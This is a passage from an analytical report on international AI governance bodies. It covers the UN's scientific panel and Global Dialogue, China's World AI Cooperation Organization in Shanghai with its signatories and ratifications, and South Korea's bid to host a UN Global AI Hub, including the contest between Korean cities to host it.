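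The new co-chairs have a harder task than their predecessors because Resolution 79/325 requires them to hold negotiations between governments on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. The results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. It has not scheduled any Dialogue after the one in New York.

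### The American objection

The US representative told the Assembly in February 2026 that the panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She cited national sovereignty and urged the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. A senior adviser from the White House science office represented the United States in Geneva and spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

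Taken literally, the charge is wrong. The panel's role is "scientific rather than regulatory", according to UNRIC's *AI explained*, and neither body can order a state or company to do anything. The United States had also let the founding resolution pass without a vote in August 2025, though it could have objected. On the same morning, it forced a vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

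The worry makes more sense as a prediction. Scientific reports can help bring about rules, as climate reports did, and the New York session is meant to produce agreed text on priorities. A government that expects to lead in AI has reason to stop such a process before it gathers support. But the United States would still have to consent to any treaty that followed. It objects to a forum in which it has one vote in 193, not to all cooperation. In June 2026 it and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI, Tanner and colleagues report.

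Spain's representative gave the most direct reply in February, saying that AI creates an interdependence between countries that no state can govern alone. This is true of the United States too, though less than of other countries, because American companies build most of the leading models and the US government can regulate them at home.

### The case for equal representation

The Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, draws the opposite conclusion from sovereignty. In August 2025 its spokesman asked for the "full inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance", because otherwise a few states would make rules that everybody must follow.

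Events in June 2026 strengthened that argument. Tucker and colleagues recount how the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide, a suspension that lasted 18 days. Hospitals or companies abroad that had built services on those models had no say in the decision and no way to appeal it.

Wider membership can also change what scientists look at. The UN panel reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Experts from only the leading AI countries would have been less likely to look for such errors.

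Still, equal representation does not give countries equal power. A resolution of 117 states cannot make a company open its laboratory or build a data centre in a country without reliable electricity. In Geneva, the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress (South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026)). Representation can also be harmful if it turns into government control. Developing countries sought guidance over the panel, which would have let every government, including those with leading AI companies to protect, put pressure on the scientists.

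### Whether talk without decisions is worth having

Some critics think the whole exercise distracts from action. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, wrote that such reports produce only "the appearance of 'doing something'" and leave the power of large technology companies intact. Tanner and colleagues summarised a closed discussion, held about two weeks after the Geneva session, where the doubts were milder. Several participants were cautiously optimistic, but others found the talks abstract and the way forward unclear. In November 2026, Guterres himself asked for a firmer global framework.

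The Geneva dialogue gave many countries their first real opportunity to influence AI governance, which justified two days of meetings. Most countries had taken no part in the earlier AI initiatives that the UN's advisory body sampled. The more common defence of the dialogue, that talks come before agreements, is weaker because many talks have led nowhere. One participant in the closed discussion suggested that the UN could coordinate existing bodies without writing new rules. This role is modest and achievable, although the UN's own agencies compete for money and mandates, according to Oweke, which makes coordination harder.

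The New York session will be a fairer test than Geneva, because its co-chairs must seek agreed text. If the "common understandings" repeat that AI has both benefits and risks, the critics will have been right. Agreement on what counts as a serious AI incident, and on whom a government should tell about one, would be much more useful. The OECD's classification of incidents offers a starting point, and the states of California and New York have worked together on a definition. Participants in the closed discussion doubted that the UN could achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem, such as how to respond when someone misuses a model that anyone can download.

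## The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025, a month before UN members agreed on the terms of their AI panel and dialogue, China proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Within a year, 29 states had signed a treaty to create it. WAICO is meant to be an intergovernmental organisation in its own right, unlike the centres in The Hague and Ljubljana, which depend on UN agencies for their international status. Its founders were still setting it up in late 2026.

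### From proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025 at the opening of the World AI Conference, an annual trade fair and policy meeting in Shanghai. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) linked the proposal to China's wish for more "open, inclusive and equitable" development and governance of AI. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said the organisation would first draft technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

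President Xi Jinping promoted the plan at the APEC summit of Pacific economies in South Korea that November. On 17 June 2026, officials said at a press conference that China was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Even then, no other government had formally announced that it would join, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026).

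The 29 states signed on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened. Several sent senior politicians. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, and Brazil sent Esther Dweck, its minister for management and innovation in public services. (Accounts differ on who signed for Russia. The Chinese ministry names Maxim Oreshkin, a senior presidential official, while the Russian government's newspaper, in Российская газета's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), names the digital minister, Maksut Shadaev.)

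Eight more states signed two weeks later: Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong (2026). Brunei and Togo sent ministers, and diplomats already posted to China signed for the other six. China also counts late signatories as founding members. On 9 November the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave the total as 38, as Xinhua (2026) reported, but did not name the newest member.

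Signing the agreement did not yet bind any of the signatories. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved it on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026), making China the first member to ratify, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). On 18 November Russia published a decree, signed by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, accepting the agreement (Vesti, 2026). In treaty law, acceptance has the same effect as ratification.

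Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026) reports that the decree requires Russia's foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government. China therefore appears to be the treaty's depositary, the state that keeps the official text and collects the ratifications.

None of these announcements gives the number of ratifications the treaty needs to enter into force. After China and Russia, eight more governments must ratify it if the threshold is ten, or 24 more if it is two thirds of the 38 founders. Some signatories have legislatures that seldom resist the government and could ratify quickly, but Brazil's Congress may take longer.

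WAICO's members agreed on it in under a year, probably mainly because it appears to oblige them to do very little. By comparison, governments took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, which obliged rich countries to cut their emissions.

### Who joined and who stayed out

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the first 37 members. SESEC is a project that represents European standards bodies in China.

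| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
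| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

These countries have roughly 3.3 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, or about 40 percent, and 1.4 billion of those live in China. A Chinese science-exchange centre that SESEC cites is more generous and estimates that they cover nearly half of the world's territory and population.

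No member of the G7 or the European Union is on the list, nor is South Korea. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates did not sign, even though they belong with China to the BRICS group of emerging economies. In Southeast Asia, Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines did not sign, though most of their neighbours did.

Many governments evidently came to Shanghai without joining. The conference drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Some of those that did not join may object to a Chinese-led body on principle, and others may be waiting to see what it costs and does.

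Some members also take part in other international AI bodies. Kenya is the only one of the 37 that also belongs to the network of AI safety institutes. Brazil and Senegal had earlier joined the Global Partnership on AI, and Malaysia has offered to host the secretariat of ASEAN's safety network. China has encouraged this overlap. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), from the state broadcaster China Central Television, states that joining does not affect a state's cooperation with third parties. A government with little AI industry of its own has good reason to join several bodies and see which ones bring it benefits.

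### What the agreement provides for

WAICO's stated purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI and to steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to China's foreign ministry. Its members commit to the principles of the UN Charter and to what the ministry calls "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". SESEC also lists respect for national sovereignty and the diversity of civilisations.

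The organisation has two main organs, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. Membership is open to every state. The Council can also grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation, so a sceptical government could ask to follow the organisation's work without joining.

The RCC, an association of communications authorities in post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). These functions are to harmonise technical standards, make sure different systems can work together, and support open-source development, in which programmers share their work for others to use and adapt.

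China Central Television reported that the agreement also covers decision-making procedures, but neither the broadcaster nor SESEC explains how the Council votes or who funds the organisation. Voting rules and funding will largely determine how much influence China has. The other 37 members could outvote China if each member has one vote and a majority decides, whereas a consensus rule would give every member a veto, including China and small states such as Dominica.

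China would pay most of WAICO's costs even under a neutral formula. It pays about 20 percent of the UN's regular budget, while the other 36 members on SESEC's list together pay around 6 percent. If WAICO's members split its costs in the same proportions, China would cover roughly three quarters. This would leave the organisation exposed to the pressures that hosts of earlier bodies could exert, whatever its voting rules.

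### Three announced priorities

The organisation's first priority is capacity building. China Central Television lists policy exchanges, technical cooperation, staff training and joint research as the means, and equal benefit for developing countries from the new wave of AI as the aim. The emphasis has changed since 2025, when Ma expected the organisation to begin with guidelines. The new emphasis probably made it easier to win support for the treaty, since governments also ranked capacity building first in the consultations before the UN's Geneva dialogue.

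WAICO's second job is to match supply with demand. If a health ministry in Zambia wanted software that can read chest X-rays, for example, WAICO might help it find a company that sells such a system, or an open model that local programmers could adapt to the country's hospitals. China Central Television connects this work to "AI+", China's term for applying AI throughout the economy, and promises results that ordinary people can reach.

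Most of the supply would have to come from China, which had more than 6,200 AI companies in 2025 and core AI industries worth about $175 billion, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Few other members have anything comparable to offer. Italy's hub in Rome also finds partners for Italian companies, but a treaty organisation with 38 members has more reason to be even-handed. WAICO could publish each request and let suppliers from any country compete for it. Without such a rule, its matching service might amount to promoting Chinese exports.

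The third priority is to support the UN, in particular by helping to carry out the Global Digital Compact and the UN's development goals. How this would work is unclear. The day after the signing, a reporter for the Chinese news site Pengpai asked the foreign ministry how WAICO would relate to the UN's platform for AI governance, according to a briefing reproduced on Webull. China Central Television reported only that the organisation would explore cooperation with the UN and with regional bodies. UNESCO has a full seat on the board of each of its category 2 centres, but SESEC's account of the agreement mentions no such seat for the UN at WAICO. The Council could at least offer the UN observer status.

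### Safety and the promise of few restrictions

Safety is one of WAICO's stated aims. RCC mentions promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy AI, and SESEC mentions mitigating risks. However, the published summaries describe no safety work that the Secretariat would carry out.

| Function | WAICO's announced plans |
|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Joint research, but no periodic review of the evidence |
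| Testing | None |
| Standard-setting | Harmonised technical standards; their legal force is unclear |
| Dialogue and coordination | Policy exchanges and shared best practice |
| Capacity building | First priority |
| Verification and enforcement | None |
| Incident reporting and emergency response | None |

The organization could most easily address safety through standard-setting. A common standard might require developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. But technical standards can just as easily cover file formats and connections between systems, and the RCC's mention of interoperability suggests a focus on these.

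China has also assured governments that membership will not place unnecessary limits on AI development in their countries. China Central Television reported this assurance in its coverage of the signing but did not attribute it to any article of the treaty, so its legal weight is uncertain, though the intent is clear. Verification is almost by definition a constraint, so WAICO is unlikely to provide it.

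The word "unnecessary" would allow members to decide later that inspections of the largest data centres were necessary, and to agree to them. But they founded the organisation on sovereign equality and consultation, so each would probably insist on judging for itself what was necessary. A more practical difficulty is that most of the advanced developers in member countries are in China, so a WAICO inspectorate would mostly inspect developers in its host country, and it would have no authority in the United States.

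A working group on testing would be much easier to create, because the Council can set one up without asking states to admit inspectors. Chinese institutes could share their methods there and compare results with other members, which they cannot do in the existing network of safety institutes. The network's joint tests showed that evaluators badly need native speakers, and WAICO's members could supply speakers of Amharic, Kazakh or Vietnamese. This work would count as training and would also improve safety.

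The lack of any testing is awkward because WAICO intends to promote open-source AI. Open models have advantages for poor countries, which can run them on their own computers and modify them, but nobody can recall a model's weights after release. If WAICO helped spread a very capable model that nobody had checked for, for example, its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, it would add to the risks it is supposed to reduce. Software for crops or clinics rarely poses that kind of danger, so a small testing programme for the most capable models would cover most of the problem.

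### China's case for founding and hosting it

Chinese officials present WAICO as a service to other countries. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, calls it a step in practising multilateralism and a response to the wish of developing countries (the Global South) to close the gap in access to digital technology. Xi made the same argument at the launch and called the organisation "an important milestone in the history of AI development".

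SESEC traces the ideas behind the proposal to the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi put forward in 2023, in particular its insistence on national sovereignty and its description of AI as a global public good. SESEC sees WAICO as the result of years of work by China to build an alternative to rules that others had written. This motive is compatible with the official one, since China could sincerely want to help poorer countries and also want to lead the organisation that helps them.

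Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* reports that officials justified the choice of Shanghai by saying that China, "especially Shanghai, has a first-mover advantage in AI", which would help attract expertise and resources from around the world. SESEC adds that Shanghai is highly international, and that WAICO gives it a counterpart to the World Data Organization in Beijing.

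These are reasonable points in Shanghai's favour, and trainees would benefit from being near companies that build advanced systems. But some designers of earlier proposals wanted a neutral host, and China is one of the two leading AI powers. Shanghai also had no competitors. Six countries bid to host the Green Climate Fund, whereas China proposed the organisation and its seat together, so other governments could only accept both or stay away. They lacked the leverage that rival bids gave UNDP in the 1990s, when it turned down Singapore's terms for the vaccine institute.

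### A seat for excluded countries, or a market for China

Supporters say WAICO gives a voice to countries that others have left out. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and thought the organisation could become one of the main institutions shaping AI worldwide. Российская газета presented it as a way to prevent digital inequality, which a race to develop AI could make worse. Russia also has a bilateral motive, since its foreign ministry describes AI as a further area of cooperation with China. Wu (2026) reported in *World AI Conference* that foreign guests in Shanghai welcomed WAICO. This is weak evidence of wider support, because Wu was reporting for Chinese state television on people who had chosen to attend.

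Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, Xinhua reported. He also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needed a seat at the table. China can fairly quote these remarks as encouragement, but they are not a UN endorsement of WAICO's rules. Guterres could have used the same words about the UN's own dialogue.

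The argument about seats is weaker than it was a few years ago. Most of the world's governments sent delegations to the UN's dialogue in Geneva shortly before the signing in Shanghai, so most of WAICO's members already had somewhere to speak. Many of them still lack computing power, trained staff and a reliable supplier. The American order that shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026 gave them a new reason to want a second source. If WAICO can provide one, it will offer something the UN dialogue does not.

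Critics worry that China will gain more from WAICO than its partners will. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and leaves open whether the result will be "genuine pluralism or de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". De facto adoption would not require any pressure. If a country's hospitals, schools and ministries all build their services on Chinese models, their technicians will learn Chinese tools and their data will be in formats that suit those tools. A later "harmonised" standard might then only formalise what everyone was already using. A European or Indian company would have to adapt its products before selling there.

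SESEC has a stake in this, since European standards bodies would lose influence if Chinese standards spread. But the mechanism is plausible, and American companies have benefited from similar effects for decades. Some governments may also willingly accept dependence on Chinese suppliers if the alternative is having no affordable supplier or depending on American ones.

Critics also complain that China is building its own institution outside the UN. This is legally correct, since WAICO is independent of the UN. Whether it undermines the UN depends on what it does. Training civil servants would not weaken the UN's panel or dialogue. WAICO would affect the UN much more if its members negotiated AI rules among themselves and then voted as a bloc at the UN.

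Early decisions should make it easier to tell which reading is more accurate. The supporters' reading would be stronger if the first director came from outside China, if other members drafted some of the standards, or if a Brazilian or Malaysian company won contracts through the matching service.

### What WAICO has done and what China has promised

WAICO's achievements so far are legal and diplomatic. China persuaded 37 other states to become founding members, and China and Russia approved the agreement in November 2026. In August, SESEC reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. In November, Guo was still describing preparations and said China intended to bring the organisation into real operation. These accounts mention no course, report, standard or test that WAICO itself has produced, which is unsurprising because its founders signed the treaty only in July.

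China's promises are larger. Guo said that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. Xi confirmed that China would fund 5,000 AI research projects, along with training programmes, seminars and cooperation centres, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. Some accounts instead describe the pledge as 5,000 training places over five years, which would be a much smaller commitment because a place on a short course costs far less than a research project.

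In either form, the promise is China's own, and China could keep it without WAICO. If China offered 5,000 training places through the organisation and divided them equally among the other 37 members, each country could send about 27 people a year. That might be enough to staff a small government AI office in Lesotho, which has a little over two million inhabitants, but it would make little difference in Indonesia, which has more than 280 million.

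## South Korea's bid for a Global AI Hub, 2025 to 2026

South Korea was trying to bring parts of existing organisations together on a single campus while China was founding a new one in Shanghai. South Korea's Global AI Hub would house AI specialists from UN agencies and work with development banks. The plan doesn't need a treaty between dozens of states, but it relies on agencies that already have headquarters, budgets and AI projects elsewhere.

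### From Gyeongju to Geneva

The bid grew out of the APEC summit in Gyeongju in autumn 2025, where Xi promoted the Shanghai organisation. The leaders adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030. Asia Business Daily's *Significance of Presenting a Comprehensive Direction for Cooperation on Global Economic Issues* describes it as the first leaders' agreement on AI to include both the United States and China.

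Korean accounts of the summit describe a larger commitment than the leaders' text contains. Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition for the AI Hub Amid Rival Bids* (2026) reported that the leaders' declaration provided for an "Asia-Pacific AI Center" in South Korea, and that negotiators had overcome opposition from some governments. In the initiative itself, which APEC (2025) published, the leaders only "acknowledge Korea's decision" to establish a national centre for training, innovation and information-sharing, which South Korea will fund and operate by itself. In the same sentence, they acknowledge similar efforts by other economies. The initiative includes no promise of money or staff from anyone else.

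The regional plan has since become more domestic. 박 (2026), in *글로벌 이어 '아태 AI 허브'까지…韓, 세계 AI 거점 속도낸다*, reported in July that the government was preparing "AI special districts" as part of an Asia-Pacific AI hub, with 10.5 billion won (about $7 million) for the first year. Companies there would get priority access to the government's computing power and data. The government chose seven districts in September, according to 이 (2026) in *정부, 아태 AI 특화지구 7곳 확정…지역 거점 '글로벌 실증허브'로*. The government wants the districts to attract foreign companies and talent and to help Korean AI companies expand abroad. This may be sensible industrial policy, but it is quite different from the regional cooperation that APEC's leaders acknowledged.

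The Global AI Hub is a separate project, which Asia Business Daily traces to a committee that the Democratic Party, now in government, set up in November 2024. There, the legislator Cha Ji-ho and Kim Woo-chang, then a professor and now the president's adviser on AI, drafted a plan for an alliance of UN agencies. After the APEC summit, Kim Woo-chang suggested gathering all international organisations' AI work in South Korea, and Prime Minister Kim Min-seok took charge of a task force to pursue the idea.

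In Geneva on 17 March 2026, a Korean vice minister and six UN agencies signed the letter of intent on the Global AI Hub. Diplomacy Beyond's *South Korea Signs Letter of Intent with Six UN Agencies* (2026) notes that the letter left the hub's governance, structure and funding for later talks. Three more agencies joined a statement in Seoul on 21 May.

| UN agency | Main field | March letter | May statement |
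|---|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization (ILO) | Work | Yes | Yes |
| International Organization for Migration (IOM) | Migration | Yes | Yes |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Telecommunications and technical standards | Yes | Yes |
| UN Development Programme (UNDP) | Development and public services | Yes | Yes |
| World Food Programme (WFP) | Food aid | Yes | Yes |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Health | Yes | Yes |
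| UN Environment Programme (UNEP) | Environment and climate | No | Yes |
| UN High Commissioner for Refugees (UNHCR) | Refugees | No | Yes |
| UN Children's Fund (UNICEF) | Children | No | Yes |

Some later accounts, including *인천, 글로벌 AI 허브 유치전 본격화… 국제기구·산학연 손잡고 총력전* (이, 2026), give the number of letters of intent as nine. That figure probably includes the three agencies that joined in May.

The heads of the ILO, IOM, ITU and UNDP spoke in Seoul. (Digital Today names Achim Steiner as UNDP's head in its English text, but the Korean beside it reads Alexander De Croo. De Croo is also the name in the photo caption of *'글로벌 AI 허브' 입지 선정 시동…전국 지자체 유치 경쟁 본격화* (박, 2026), so "Steiner" looks like a translation error.)

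### What the hub would do

Digital Today lists three roles for the hub. It would promote AI in developing countries through policy, technical standards and guidelines. It would help agencies and countries share data, models and trial results. It would also develop and apply tools for problems such as climate change, health, food and refugees. Later Korean descriptions add jobs to that list of problems.

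The Korean negotiators proposed that the UN first build a joint platform staffed by specialists, and that each agency then apply AI to its own projects, Asia Business Daily reported. If a flood cut the roads in a poor region, for example, the WFP would need to know which roads its lorries could use, UNHCR and IOM which camps the water would reach, and UNICEF which schools were cut off. One model that analyses satellite images could serve all four agencies, which might otherwise each pay for their own.

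Satellite images are relatively easy to share, but personal records are much harder, because a refugee could be in danger if the government they fled obtained their file. The agencies would therefore be wise to start with maps, weather forecasts and translation, and to leave case files where they are.

The hub's legal form is still unclear. *류제명 "한국, 국제기구·은행·산학계 잇는 '글로벌 AI 허브' 구축"* (홍, 2026) describes it as going beyond a single international organisation. In practice it would probably be a cluster of offices, each answering to its own parent organisation, so no single body could settle disputes between agencies over money or priorities. Breeze in Busan suggested that it might be more modest than a campus, perhaps a training platform or several functions spread over different sites.

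### Safety and accountability

Officials who speak about the hub mostly use "safe" and "responsible" to mean that AI should be fair and widely available. At the May event the head of the ITU, worried that many people will go without AI, warned that "unchecked AI divides risk becoming AI-driven inequalities". *배경훈 "글로벌AI 허브 곧 출범"...50개국 앞에서 국제협력 구상 제시* (박, 2026) reports that in October the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promised responsible use that would benefit all of humanity. An official in Cha's office used "safely" differently, to describe sharing data without depending on the United States or China.

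These legitimate concerns differ from the ones that led governments to create AI safety institutes. The hub's three roles do not include testing models for dangerous capabilities, inspecting developers or collecting incident reports. The planned trials would show whether a tool works in a hospital or a port. They could identify an unreliable diagnosis system, but they would not show whether the general-purpose model it is built on could help someone make a biological weapon.

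In 전자신문's *유엔 글로벌 AI 허브, 대한민국이 설계하는 'AI 시대의 제네바'* (2026), Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the Korean AI company 42Maru, proposed a more ambitious role for the hub, arguing that governments and agencies should use it to discuss criteria for checking AI safety and rules for high-impact systems. His proposal is not government policy. But South Korea already belongs to the network of safety institutes, so it could ask its own institute to test any powerful model before the hub offered it to other countries. That would not require a new treaty or a large budget.

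Accountability is a more immediate problem, because even a simple tool can harm someone. Suppose a Korean company trains a model on IOM data, the hub distributes it, and a government uses it to decide which families receive aid. If the model wrongly excludes a family, the company can blame the data, IOM can blame the software, and the government can blame both. UN agencies generally have immunity from national courts, so the family probably could not sue IOM. The partners could prevent much of this confusion by naming one organisation as responsible for each tool and setting up a complaints procedure that ordinary people can use.

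In July, however, 박 reported that the Korean government was aiming for special districts where no regulation would restrict AI development, trials or the use of data, in fields including medicine and robotics. Relaxed rules can be useful for a supervised experiment. But if companies supplied UN agencies with tools developed in those districts, the agencies would need to do the checks that the Korean authorities had skipped.

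### The case for South Korea

Korean officials describe AI as a public good. The official in Cha's office told Asia Business Daily that treating AI as "a basic social good" fitted the UN's philosophy. At home, the government calls this idea an "AI basic society", in which everyone shares the benefits. Contributing to a global AI basic society is one of the three pillars of its national plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026).

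The same plan aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, and the prime minister presented the hub as part of that effort. *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that in July President Lee Jae-myung promised to make the country a core part of an "irreplaceable" AI supply chain. A country can try both to provide AI as a public good and to become an irreplaceable supplier, but the two aims conflict at some point. A poor country gets the most from a public good if it can use and adapt it without relying on one supplier, whereas an irreplaceable supplier benefits from that reliance.

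The industrial argument is stronger, because South Korea makes advanced chips, has its own AI companies and can afford to support a campus. Breeze in Busan adds that the country has hosted the Green Climate Fund and has had a national AI law in force since January 2026. Hosting the fund is the better evidence, since it shows that South Korea can negotiate a host-country agreement and keep to it.

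Officials also say that South Korea is independent of both the United States and China. Breeze in Busan objects that South Korea cannot credibly claim to be neutral, because it is an American treaty ally and its economy is closely tied to the chip trade. South Korea could more plausibly promise to keep the hub from becoming a tool of any one power. Agencies can test that promise by asking where the hub's models and computing power will come from. If the hub relied on American models, an order like the one that suspended two Anthropic models in June 2026 could interrupt its work. South Korea is developing its own foundation models, but 홍 reported that its national AI computing centre is not due to be finished until 2028.

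The most original part of the bid is the plan to pool staff. According to Asia Business Daily, the Korean team concluded that UN agencies were competing with one another, had lost American funding and had no AI experts. The last claim must be an exaggeration, given how many AI projects the agencies run, but it is believable that they have too few experts. If each of the nine agencies employed two good AI engineers, no pair could build, secure and test a model and support its users, but a combined team of 18 might.

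With pooling, though, an engineer in South Korea would be seven or eight hours ahead of colleagues in Geneva and further from the people who know what the agency needs. Asia Business Daily reported that American and European employees of international organisations preferred to work in Western countries, and that this had counted against the bid. The European Medicines Agency's move to Amsterdam showed how damaging such preferences can be, even when the new city is popular.

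### Business for Korean companies

The government included Korean business in the plan from the start. *South Korea signs letter of intent with 6 UN agencies* (Gokce, 2026) reported that the government described the hub as a platform for UN bodies and the country's public and private sectors. Cha told Asia Business Daily that designing global standards with UN agencies "will create opportunities for Korean AI companies".

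Kim Dong-hwan wanted a formal arrangement for Korean companies and research institutes to carry out the hub's public projects, trials and joint research, and for Korean companies to have their own route into international public procurement. Without such links, Kim argued, the hub might be only a diplomatic symbol. The argument makes sense for a host that has to justify the expense to taxpayers. But if the WFP needed crop-forecasting software for Kenya, a reserved route might lead it to choose a Korean product over a better or cheaper Kenyan one.

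A reasonable compromise would let Korean companies run trials at home, where they know the hospitals and ports, and require open competition when an agency buys a tool for use abroad. The hub's standards need similar care, because if Korean companies helped write rules that suited their own products, other countries could make the same complaint that European standards bodies make about Shanghai.

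### The reported bidding war

Asia Business Daily reported in May that seven countries had competed for the hub: South Korea, the United States, China, Japan, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India. An unnamed senior Korean official said that the others had offered "enormous contributions" and that South Korea had won with its competence and vision.

The story comes from the presidential office, the government and the ruling party, all of which benefit if the victory looks difficult. The article gives no financial figures and does not explain who invited the bids or chose between them. By contrast, the criteria and list of candidates for the Green Climate Fund contest were public.

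There is some independent sign of Swiss interest. According to Diplomacy Beyond, President Guy Parmelin asked for a telephone call with the Korean prime minister, held the day after the Geneva signing, and said he wished to continue discussing the hub. Switzerland hosts several of the agencies involved and would have reason to worry about losing their staff even if it had never made a rival offer.

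The American bid is harder to believe. According to the same article, the United States had suspended funding to the UN, and a month before the Geneva signing it had opposed the UN's scientific panel on AI. Perhaps American officials wanted a hub they could shape. Unless another government or one of the agencies confirms the contest, it is best to treat the story as the winning side's account.

### Whether South Korea has won

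Asia Business Daily wrote that South Korea had "succeeded in its bid" for the hub. Nine agencies and five banks have publicly supported the plan, more than have backed most planned centres. Gilbert Houngbo, the head of the ILO, told President Lee that his agency was ready to take an active part, according to the newspaper's *President Lee Tells ILO Director-General*. Houngbo also congratulated Lee on the hub's "launch", although it had not opened.

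Much less is in place legally. In March, Breeze in Busan noted that nobody had announced a headquarters agreement and that the hub's legal status, immunities, staffing, finances and administrative autonomy were unsettled. The Korean reports from October and November mention no agreement either. On 19 October Bae said the hub would launch "soon", but less than two weeks earlier 홍 had reported that the government was still trying to set up an office for it.

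The hub's funding is also unclear. The government obtained 500 million won, a few hundred thousand dollars, to select a site. 박 traced this money to a supplementary budget that parliament passed in April 2026. The 500 million won is less than a twentieth of the first-year budget for the special districts, and far below the $5 million to $7 million a year that Brookings considered the minimum for a new international body. In May the government was discussing what to include for the hub in its 2027 budget, but Asia Business Daily gave no figure.

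The government was also negotiating with the UN over how many people the agencies would send and what share of the staff would be Korean. If the agencies lend a handful of people for a year at South Korea's expense, the hub will be close to a national centre with visiting international staff. The agencies will have a stake in the hub's survival if they move permanent posts there and pay for some of them.

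Cha's team said that a senior UN official had never seen the organisation unite and sign an agreement so quickly. The speed is less surprising because the letter of intent was not binding. South Korea wants to open the hub in 2027. UNESCO's centre in Ljubljana opened 26 months after its technical mission. At that pace, counting from the Geneva signing, the hub would open in May 2028. A small office could open sooner, especially if one or two agencies went first under their own agreements.

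### The contest between cities

The science ministry will choose the site through an open competition. 김 reported that Incheon expects a call for proposals in December, a deadline in January 2027 and a decision around February. These dates are the city's forecast, not an official timetable.

Incheon's main argument is its experience hosting international organisations. Its Songdo district already houses 15, including the Green Climate Fund, and the city met their representatives in July to discuss the bid, according to Asia Business Daily's *Incheon City Holds Meeting of International Organization Representatives*. On 30 November about 100 politicians, academics and others gathered to adopt a joint declaration of support. The city also offers its airport, port and biotechnology companies as places to test AI tools, and plans to launch a council of companies, universities and public bodies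 on 16 December to organise the tests.

Gwangju, in the south-west, has set out in more detail what the hub could do. Asia Business Daily's *Gwangju Should Leap Forward as a Hub for International Cooperation* summarises a report by the Gwangju Institute, which proposes a data platform for UN agencies, support for developing countries, trials of AI in public services and a forum on norms. In support of the city's case, the institute cites a national data centre with more than 2,500 advanced processors and the pro-democracy uprising of May 1980, which it thinks makes Gwangju a suitable place to discuss democratic control over AI.

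The Gwangju Institute acknowledges that Muan airport must return to normal operation and that foreign residents of the city need more international schools, healthcare and housing. It says Gwangju wants to host the hub because other Korean regions now have their own AI centres, so being the national leader is no longer enough to keep attracting companies and jobs.

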